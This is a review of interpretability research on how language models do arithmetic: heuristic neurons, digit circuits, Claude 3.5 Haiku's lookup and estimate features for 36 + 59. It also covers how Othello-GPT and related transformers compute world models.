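A rule about numbers should be useful however a problem is worded. Stolfo and colleagues found early signs that GPT-J uses some of the same components for different wordings. They ranked the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, and half of the top 400 for problems in digits were also among the top 400 for the same kind of problem in number words. The overlap expected by chance was about 10%, and the overlap for a task that only required the model to repeat a number from the prompt was 22% to 23%.

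Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same heuristic neurons when arithmetic is presented in different formats. They searched for important neurons separately in bare sums, word problems and Python code, using Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. The three lists agreed most closely when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as the lists grew longer. So the models seem to have a core of arithmetic neurons shared across formats, along with others that are more specific to one format.

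Removing the core made faithfulness fall rapidly in all three formats, while removing an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The team also kept the core and replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their average activity. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to the full model's level once the core contained enough neurons. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the core is sufficient only for the late part of the calculation.

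A model's accuracy can differ between formats even when they share neurons. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of multiplication problems written as code, 75% written as bare symbols and 65% written as word problems. To test what goes wrong, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the successful run into the failed one.

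Transferring the activations of neurons that were among the top 50 per layer in every format corrected more than 97% of failed symbolic additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Activations from word problems corrected about 90% of failed divisions, while those from code gave less consistent results. Transferring the activations of random neurons corrected almost no failures.

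Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses a shared circuit across formats, and that failures come mostly from differences in that circuit's activity. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can produce the right answer in a format where the model had failed, but not why they were in the wrong state. In the successful run, their activations already favour the right token, so copying them supplies the answer even if the original fault lay earlier, for example in how attention brings the numbers together. Mamidanna and colleagues' cut-down route, which worked for bare sums, failed on stories and code.

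Naganna and colleagues also applied the 0.6 matching test in each format. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the types found in any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. Both figures were well above chance. The neurons' roles are therefore similar across formats, though often not identical. For additions in symbols, nearly four in five labels concerned the answer rather than the inputs, which makes it more important to find out how the neurons combine the two numbers.

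### Arithmetic neurons in ordinary text

In all these studies, researchers chose arithmetic problems and looked for neurons that mattered for solving them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the next word together. Among thousands of groups, they found eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 that support addition, and 42 in layers 18 to 21 that support multiplication.

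One passage mentions 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, and stops just before the number of remaining cases. The model predicted "three" as the next word with a probability of 0.88. When the researchers removed the eight addition neurons, it predicted "four" instead. When they removed the multiplication neurons, it completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47.

The figures of eight neurons and 200 per layer measure different things. Shilov and colleagues left every other layer intact and considered only the five most influential neurons per layer on each passage. Their result, which doesn't rely on a list of tasks or rule types, confirms that small sets of neurons do arithmetic in ordinary text. It doesn't show that these neurons follow the particular rules in Nikankin and colleagues' list. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also reuses its ordinary base-10 addition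 for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

The idea of a bag of heuristics also applies to comparing quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A reliable method would convert both to the same unit. A cruder one would combine two cues, that 110 is a larger number than 1.2 and that a metre is a larger unit than a centimetre.

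Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B favoured one answer when comparing two metric lengths. When the lengths were close, the true difference between them explained only 2% of the variation on new examples, while a weighted sum of cues that recorded just which number and which unit was larger explained 76%. Changing the model's internal activity along directions linked to those cues also shifted its answers more effectively than the alternatives did. These results support the general idea of adding up partial cues, but they don't test the neuron-level account of arithmetic, because the study defines a heuristic by the structure of the task rather than by the behaviour of single neurons.

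### Whether the rules belong to digit circuits

If a short recipe does connect the rules, working digit by digit is an obvious candidate. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. ("Modular" here means the mechanism has separate parts, not that the addition wraps round.) They used three-digit problems without carries and tested each group by copying its activity from one problem into another.

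If a group of neurons handles only the units digit, copying its activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama-3-8B, the answer changed to exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. Other combinations of digits gained much less probability. The groups are large, though. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them.

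Baeumel and colleagues then examined the neurons most sensitive to each column and found rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues had described. A neuron for even answers was in the units group, and one for answers between 900 and 999 was in the hundreds group. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

The suggestion works well for rules such as "ends in 8" or "leaves 4 after division by 5", which depend only on the last digit, but less well for the subtraction neuron that responds to answers divisible by 8, because that test requires the last three digits. Digit circuits could therefore account for a large part of the bag, but not all of it.

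The digit circuits also don't explain carries. When the team copied the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model mostly favoured 572. It would have favoured 582 if the units group had also passed a carry to the tens. Some other mechanism, not yet found, must supply the carry, so the digit circuits are only part of an addition algorithm.

### Models that read one digit at a time

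A model with single-digit tokens has an easier immediate task than Llama-3-8B because it can write 578 one digit at a time, starting with the 5. Baeumel and colleagues found that when Gemma 2 9B was about to write the first digit, a hundreds group dominated the layers they examined. A tens group was large in only a few layers, and there was no units group.

Gemma models may also use different methods for different kinds of arithmetic problems. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that the smaller Gemma-2-2b uses substantially different computations for closely related types of two-number arithmetic.

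Writing the leftmost digit first creates a problem with carries. The first digit of 147 + 255 is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry that passes through the tens column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models predict a carry from the next column alone. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to exactly 9, as 4 and 5 do here, that column doesn't determine whether there is a carry, so the model's prediction is a guess.

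Tests on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use single-digit tokens, supported this rule. The models were accurate on the first digit when the tens digits alone determined the carry, and made many more mistakes when the tens digits summed to 9. Linear probes could hardly recover the answer's units digit while the models were producing the first digit; their accuracy was below 24% in every layer.

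The researchers also calculated that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. The agreement is less exact than it appears because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs in one pair out of ten. Guessing in those cases would give about 95% accuracy, so results above that suggest that the models sometimes have information from further ahead. The concentration of errors in sums with a 9 is stronger evidence for the rule than the overall accuracy.

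Llama-3-8B showed the same weakness when its answer was too long for one token. It splits numbers into groups of three digits, so for 111,382 + 111,634 it generates "223" before "016". The carry into the thousands digit starts in the tens column, two places to the right. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums like this.

Looking one column ahead is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, because it usually works but sometimes fails. It also resembles a simplified version of carry lookahead, the exact parallel method described earlier. These models seem to detect a carry from the next column fairly reliably, but much less so when the carry has to pass through a column whose digits sum to 9.

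## Lookup features and parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The neuron studies did not establish how a network combines two numbers to get a digit of the answer, or where the carry comes from. Two companion papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggest answers to both questions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to a range of tasks. Both papers work through the sum 36 + 59.

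### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features. A feature works like a neuron, except that it can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer as well as its own. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

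(squared difference between the MLP outputs and the transcoder's outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty that keeps most features inactive on any given token. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The transcoder's outputs differ from Haiku's by about 22% on a normalised measure. In a smaller 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLP layers with a transcoder preserved the model's top prediction on only about half of a set of fairly hard test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the difference back as a fixed error term and hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly Haiku's output on that one prompt.

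Fixing the attention patterns also makes it simple to calculate how much one feature affects another. If feature s has activation a, and w is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to a later feature t, then

influence of s on t = a × w

The influences on t add up to its total input, and t fires if that total passes its threshold. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the influences as arrows, running from the tokens of the prompt to the answer. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. The pruned graph typically has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour than the full graph. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

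An attribution graph describes the stand-in model, which could reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. The team therefore treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it by changing activity inside Haiku itself.

### Reading a feature from a grid

To see what the addition features respond to, the team ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. Haiku solved every one. The researchers then plotted each feature's activity at the "=" position on a grid, with one number on each axis, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Three patterns matter most:

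| Kind of feature | Pattern on the grid | Examples active for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Add feature | Horizontal or vertical stripes | "Add a number ending in 9"; "add about 57" |
| Lookup feature | Separate points or patches | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9"; "about 36 plus about 60" |
| Sum feature | Diagonal stripes | "Sum ends in 5"; "sum is about 92"; "sum ends in 95" |

An add feature depends on only one of the numbers, so its activity stays the same along a row or column. A sum feature depends on the total, so it produces diagonals. For example, 36 + 59, 37 + 58 and 38 + 57 all equal 95 and lie on the same diagonal. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 requires one number to end in 6 and the other in 9, so it produces dots ten squares apart.

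The grid covers every problem of this kind, so researchers can use it to correct mistakes that are easy to make with ordinary text. When they had only passages from the training data, they mistook the 6-and-9 feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because the next number in those passages usually did end in 5. The two are easy to tell apart on the grid, where the 6-and-9 feature appears as dots and a "sum ends in 5" feature would appear as diagonals.

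### From 36 and 59 to 95

Early features at the positions of the two numbers respond to different properties of each. For 36, one responds to numbers near 30, another to 36 itself and another to numbers ending in 6. Attention then brings this information to the "=" position, where the model does most of the calculation along two main routes.

The first route estimates the size of the answer. "Add about 57" feeds into "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds into "sum is about 92". The second route works out the last digit. "Add a number ending in 9" feeds into the 6-and-9 lookup feature, which feeds into "sum ends in 5". The two routes meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the token "95". Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third route of intermediate precision.

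The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but it is close enough to identify 95, because the next nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. For any sum, if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true answer, the true answer is the nearest number with the right last digit. Every other number with that last digit is at least 10 away from the true answer, and so more than 5 away from the estimate. Each route raises the scores of the numbers that fit it, and both raise the score of 95, so Haiku doesn't need a separate step to find the nearest candidate.

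The size route also makes an explicit carry unnecessary. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties gives a sum from 80 to 98, so if we know only the tens digits and that the sum ends in 5, it could be 85 or 95. A pupil would choose between them by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9. Haiku's size features partly reflect the units digits, since they distinguish a number near 36 from one near 30, which is enough to put the estimate closer to 95 than to 85.

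Findings from other models fit this picture. The units group that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B doesn't pass on a carry. Mueller and colleagues tested for a carry variable in two-digit addition and at first seemed to find one at the last position, in the middle layers, but the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry in their test pairs. The supposed carry variable failed completely on randomly chosen pairs, so they had probably found the tens digit. For models that write sums one digit at a time, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses probes to look for both the carry and a continuous "carry potential".

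### Why the network needs a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument that a feature cannot go directly from two numbers to a property of their sum. Suppose that a feature receives an input g(a) from the first number and h(b) from the second, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Whatever g and h are,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be above the threshold. Then at least one bracket on the right must also be above it, so the feature will wrongly fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

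However, a single feature can detect one combination of final digits. For example, it can receive a moderate input when the first number ends in 6 and another when the second ends in 9, and activate only when the two inputs together reach its threshold. A later feature can then respond to any of several such combinations. Five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8), and Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8.

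The argument depends on the type of unit. It holds for the transcoder's features and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, for Haiku's own neurons. Llama-3-8B's neurons are less limited because they multiply two responses together. For example, if s is the sum of the two numbers, the product (s − 4.5) × (5.5 − s) is positive for only one whole number, 5. A model with such neurons could in principle detect a sum without a lookup step, so some language models may not have lookup features like Haiku's.

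### From a bag of heuristics to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as a step from a bag of heuristics to a "Graph of Heuristics". Many of Haiku's features resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, such as "the answer ends in 5" or "the answer is around 50". The graph adds the order of these features, with features of the inputs feeding lookup features, which feed rough sum features, which feed precise ones.

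This makes the process look more like an algorithm than the neuron studies suggested, because it has ordered steps and intermediate results. One short recipe also explains why the rules fit together: find the last digit, estimate the size, and choose the number that satisfies both. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Haiku uses several heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program", partly because almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers. That reason is weak, because the fifteen remainder neurons described earlier add exactly even though none of them represents the complete answer. A better reason for doubt is that the recipe has been worked out only for numbers up to 99. Estimating to within 5 is much harder with longer numbers, and the graphs don't show what Haiku does then.

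### Suppressing one route at a time

If the two routes are separate, damaging one should leave the other working. The team tested this by setting groups of features in Haiku to −2 times their normal activity and measuring the effect on later features and the answer.

Suppressing the last-digit feature of either number shut down the whole last-digit route, including the 6-and-9 lookup feature and "sum ends in 5", but left "sum is about 92" mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size route and the final features that depend on it, while the last-digit route kept working.

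Suppressing these features also changed the answers. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although by the same logic 6 + 6 should have given 92. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the lookup feature spread the prediction over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the size route alone narrows the answer to a window less than ten wide.

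The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in its features. With attention fixed, suppressing a feature will almost certainly affect the features it feeds directly, because the researchers drew the graph's arrows from the same weights that the experiment uses. Effects several steps later, especially on Haiku's output, could have contradicted the graph.

### Sums in tables and citations

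The 6-and-9 lookup feature is also active in many texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6. The feature fired just before 45, the minute when that period ended. It was also active in a table of costs that rose by a nearly constant amount each month.

The most surprising case is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, for which the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph contains five features also seen in plain sums and two groups of features for journals, one for those founded around 1960 and one for those founded in a year ending in 0. When the team replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the 9-and-9 feature, the model's answer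 changed from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup account predicts.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides similar evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, using less extreme interventions. The study identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that matter for addition. On one set of questions about what time it will be in a given number of hours, the model answered 86% correctly. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced its accuracy to 48%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 79%.

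Reuse on this scale is hard to reconcile with a store of memorised problems. The feature for 6 and 9 behaves more like an entry in a table of single-digit sums that other parts of the network can use. A sum can also serve as an intermediate result. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9", but they also feed features that use the 9 in a further step when the context shows that a multiplication follows. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

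### The method that Haiku describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", then added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before.

The reply is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the graph shows no carrying step, and it includes an estimate of the total, which the reply leaves out. The graph is incomplete, so Haiku may compute a carry that the graph doesn't show. There is stronger evidence for the estimate, because suppressing the size features changed the features for the final sum.

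Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learns to add and how it learns to explain addition. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learns to add through weight adjustments that make correct answers more likely, and nothing in that process requires its method to match its explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether further training can teach models to describe their internal mechanisms accurately, and whether a model can describe itself better than other models can.

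### Replications in other models

Ameisen and colleagues found the same families of features in their 18-layer model, but the features were less precise. The model got 98.6% of the sums right. Since May 2025, outside researchers have been able to make attribution graphs for openly available models using software that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, because they traced influence between the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using a transcoder. On the same 10,000 sums, they measured how well each neuron's contribution separated answers with a given last digit from all others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best neuron for each of the ten digits scored at least 0.93. Neurons linked to the tens digit had noisier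 patterns, and the researchers suggest they may be estimating the whole sum instead. This matches Haiku's combination of an exact last digit and a rough size.

They also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. Apart from 10, they found clear cases only for 2 and 5, which both divide 10, and nothing better than chance for 3 or 7. So when Llama adds, most remainder rules probably follow from the last digit. The search used only properties of the answer, so it didn't test whether Llama has lookup features.

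*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoder features with neurons. In three openly available transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B, most of the features involved in addition closely matched the neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* had identified. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The study attributes a second group of features, which matched the neurons less well and had little effect, to the way transcoders are trained. So "features" and "heuristic neurons" are largely the same units, at least in Llama. Outside researchers can't make this comparison for Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights.

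### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given. They show that information about 36 reached the "=" position, but not why the attention heads moved it there. This is a modest loss for a bare sum, but it was a serious one for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because a feature marked option B as correct, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

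The error terms are a second gap, because they influence later features but nobody can interpret them or trace where they come from. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is one of the successes they chose to present.

Each graph also describes a single prompt. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues partly overcame this limitation by examining the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. They found the same progression from add features to lookup features to sum features across two-digit problems. For other tasks, the choice of prompt can matter a good deal. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. One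 feature it found was active only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. A graph for a war that began in 1750 would have missed that feature and probably shown a different specialised one.

The interventions can show that a route influences Haiku's answer and in which direction, but not how much of the normal answer depends on it. Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer too little, so the team sets features to negative values, which they never have in normal operation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that each group of features captures only part of a mechanism, and that the rest keeps working when they remove the group. They also typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

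## Local rules in a network trained on the board game Othello

When a network does a sum, researchers rarely know which intermediate results to look for. This is easier with a board game, because anyone with the list of moves can work out the position after each one. In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over every trapped disc. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

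Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, on lists of moves from random games. It has 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It received neither the rules nor a view of the board, and it learned which moves are legal, not which are good. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, its error rate is 0.01%, compared with 93.29% before training.

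### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues (2023) recovered the state of the board from the network's activations, but only with non-linear probes. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got about 75% of squares right. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, so a square's label can change between turns even when its disc stays the same colour. With these labels, linear probes got 99.6% of squares right in the best layer.

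Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information. They added a direction, such as the one for "mine", to the residual stream so that the encoded board differed from the real one in one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 when they left the stream unchanged. The network therefore uses its board representation to choose moves, but these experiments do not show how it works out the board from a list of moves.

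### A rule about four squares

Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager took up that question in July 2024. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each tied to a few squares. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the same project, traces one of them to neuron 421 in layer 1:

If A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

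The four squares lie in a line that starts at the edge of the board. The opponent has just played A4, so the disc there is "theirs". B4 is also "theirs" if it already belonged to the opponent, or if it belonged to the player about to move and A4 trapped it and flipped it. The rule is wrong about B4 only if A4 was legal because it flipped discs along another line, and B4 still belongs to the player about to move. The rule does not depend on the discs' colours, so it is a heuristic in the ordinary sense.

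An earlier neuron, number 377 in layer 0, enforces the rule's condition on B4. By default it suppresses neuron 421. If B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, three attention heads suppress neuron 377, so neuron 421 can fire. When the rule fires wrongly, the network gets the affected squares right only in later layers.

The case study traces this one example well, but offers the extension to the whole board as a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues also found that the encoded state of a square often moves up and down across the first five layers, as it would if many fallible rules each contributed to it. However, they trained their probe on a later layer, so some of that movement could come from applying the probe to layers where it fits less well.

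Once someone has played on a square, it never becomes empty again, so the list of moves is enough to determine which squares are occupied, without tracking the order of play. Attention heads in the first layer pass on this information, and a probe applied after them can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Ownership is harder to determine because it can change many times in a game.

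### From the board to the legal moves

The second half of the task is to find the legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with an empty square at one end and the player's disc at the other. They scored each neuron as a detector of these patterns using F1, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all allow the same move. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

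Removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they support by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03%. Removing them in the last layer raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last layer evens out the predictions, since the training games consist of randomly chosen legal moves.

The effect in the middle layers is specific but small. It could be small because several neurons support the same move, or because the neurons don't matter much. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this better by removing related neurons together. For each neuron, they first fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of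 the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

For each square, Singh and colleagues then chose two patterns that make a move there legal and removed the neurons whose trees responded to the first. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the first pattern was on the board, and by 0.031 when only the second was. Outside the middle of the board, the probability dropped below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the first pattern and 0.76% with the second. So the neurons help with the patterns their trees describe. But in most cases the move remained fairly probable without them, and the researchers conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms.

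### An accurate board computed by a bag of rules

Othello-GPT can be described both as having a world model and as using a bag of heuristics, because the first description concerns what the residual stream contains partway through the network and the second concerns the steps that put it there. Many fallible rules can together produce an accurate board, just as loose numerical rules can single out 158. Writers on language models nonetheless often treat world models and heuristics as rivals. *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM* (Mitchell, 2025), for instance, sets the evidence for world models in games like Othello against evidence that the networks' abilities come from large "bags of heuristics".

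Four separate claims are involved, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Claim | Test | Result for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the board | Linear probes | Up to 99.6% of squares correct |
| It uses the encoded board | Change a square and check the predicted moves | Average errors fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
| Local rules compute the board | Trace a neuron's inputs and outputs | One rule traced in detail |
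| No shorter procedure generates the rules | No direct test so far | Open |

Evidence that a network encodes the board doesn't show that it uses the encoding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that even a single-layer network encodes the board linearly, but only deeper networks use this encoding to make predictions.

Even the full Othello-GPT doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few empty squares are left, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler check might be enough. Changing the encoded board late in the game still changed the predictions, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

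The rules appear to write to one shared record of the board. Singh and colleagues removed the directions their probes used in layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes did no better than chance, which makes a second linear copy of the board unlikely.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide the clearest case of a network using one kind of encoded board for two procedures. They trained a single network on ordinary Othello and on a variant in which a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards in the two games. A probe trained on one game could edit the encoded board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe.

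A small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. Some moves are legal in only one of the two games. Before any move had revealed the game, the network split its probability on these moves almost equally, with 48% on those legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit raised that share to 68% or lowered it to 1%. So knowing how a network stores a board tells us little about which rules it uses to fill in the board.

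### Whether a shorter procedure lies behind the rules

Lin and colleagues could not rule out that Othello-GPT learns a compact algorithm alongside its local rules. Later work also complicates the local-rules account. According to Singh and colleagues, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) identified circuits that are not rule-based and that carry changes of ownership across the board from move to move.

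Such circuits can exist alongside neurons that follow rules. The neurons that decision trees describe well are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where the network finds legal moves. The earlier layers compute who owns each disc, and the evidence for simple rules in those layers depends much more on the A4 example.

Readers who commented on the 2024 study objected that this network may not be able to use a tidier method. A person would update the board after every move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only 8 layers. It also can't start from the board it worked out for the previous move, because an attention head can read only what earlier layers have written at earlier positions. If the network finishes each board in layer 5, the finished board comes too late for the layers computing the next one. Those layers have to work with partly computed information, and rules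 that are probably right are a sensible way to use it.

The commenters also pointed out that the network has to check every square in a single pass. A programmer could write one check and repeat it in a loop, but the network needs a separate copy of the check for each square. Having many local rules therefore doesn't mean the method is poor, and one commenter thought it might be close to the best this architecture allows.

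This defence works better for legal moves than for the board. One sentence of the rules generates all 1,036 patterns. For example, three lines run from a corner square, and each has room for one to six trapped discs, so the corner has 18 patterns. A network with a perfect detector for every pattern would be running an exact algorithm in parallel, like a fixed addition circuit generated from a short recipe. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports something similar for Sudoku, where a transformer represents the rules through localized checks on the game's constraints.

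Nobody has found a comparable recipe for the A4 rule. The rule ignores colours, and it doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. "Bag of heuristics" therefore seems a more accurate description of how the network tracks ownership than of how it finds legal moves.

### Planetary orbits and city streets

Researchers have drawn similar conclusions about heuristics from behaviour alone. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to test whether its predictions for new cases would follow Newton's law.

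Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the forces the network predicted, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas left out distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics. Its poor predictions are good evidence that it doesn't use Newton's law, but the five formulas are weak evidence that it uses five different laws, because a formula search can return almost anything when the predictions are bad.

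Alternatively, the network may use a compact method that the researchers weren't testing for. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that dividing each coordinate into 7,000 tokens had left the original network with a poor map of space. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler version of the task. Given the last 100 positions, a transformer encoded the ellipse's shape almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only the last two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

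Kepler's method is to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and it predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the version based on forces. A network that used this method could easily fail a test for Newton's law, though the method is hardly a bag of heuristics. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which showed that the networks encode these quantities but not that they use them.

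Vafa and colleagues applied a related test to Othello. They gave each board a random label, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether different lists of moves leading to the same board received the same prediction. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better at this than an untrained one, and was worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to give the same prediction to boards with the same legal moves. But when the task was to predict which colour had more discs, earlier training on Othello raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The network's knowledge of the board evidently transfers to some new tasks, even if the network doesn't rely on it when the labels are arbitrary.

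A network's behaviour can mislead us about what it has learned. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and tried to reconstruct the street map from the networks' turns. The reconstructed map was full of impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for that intersection.

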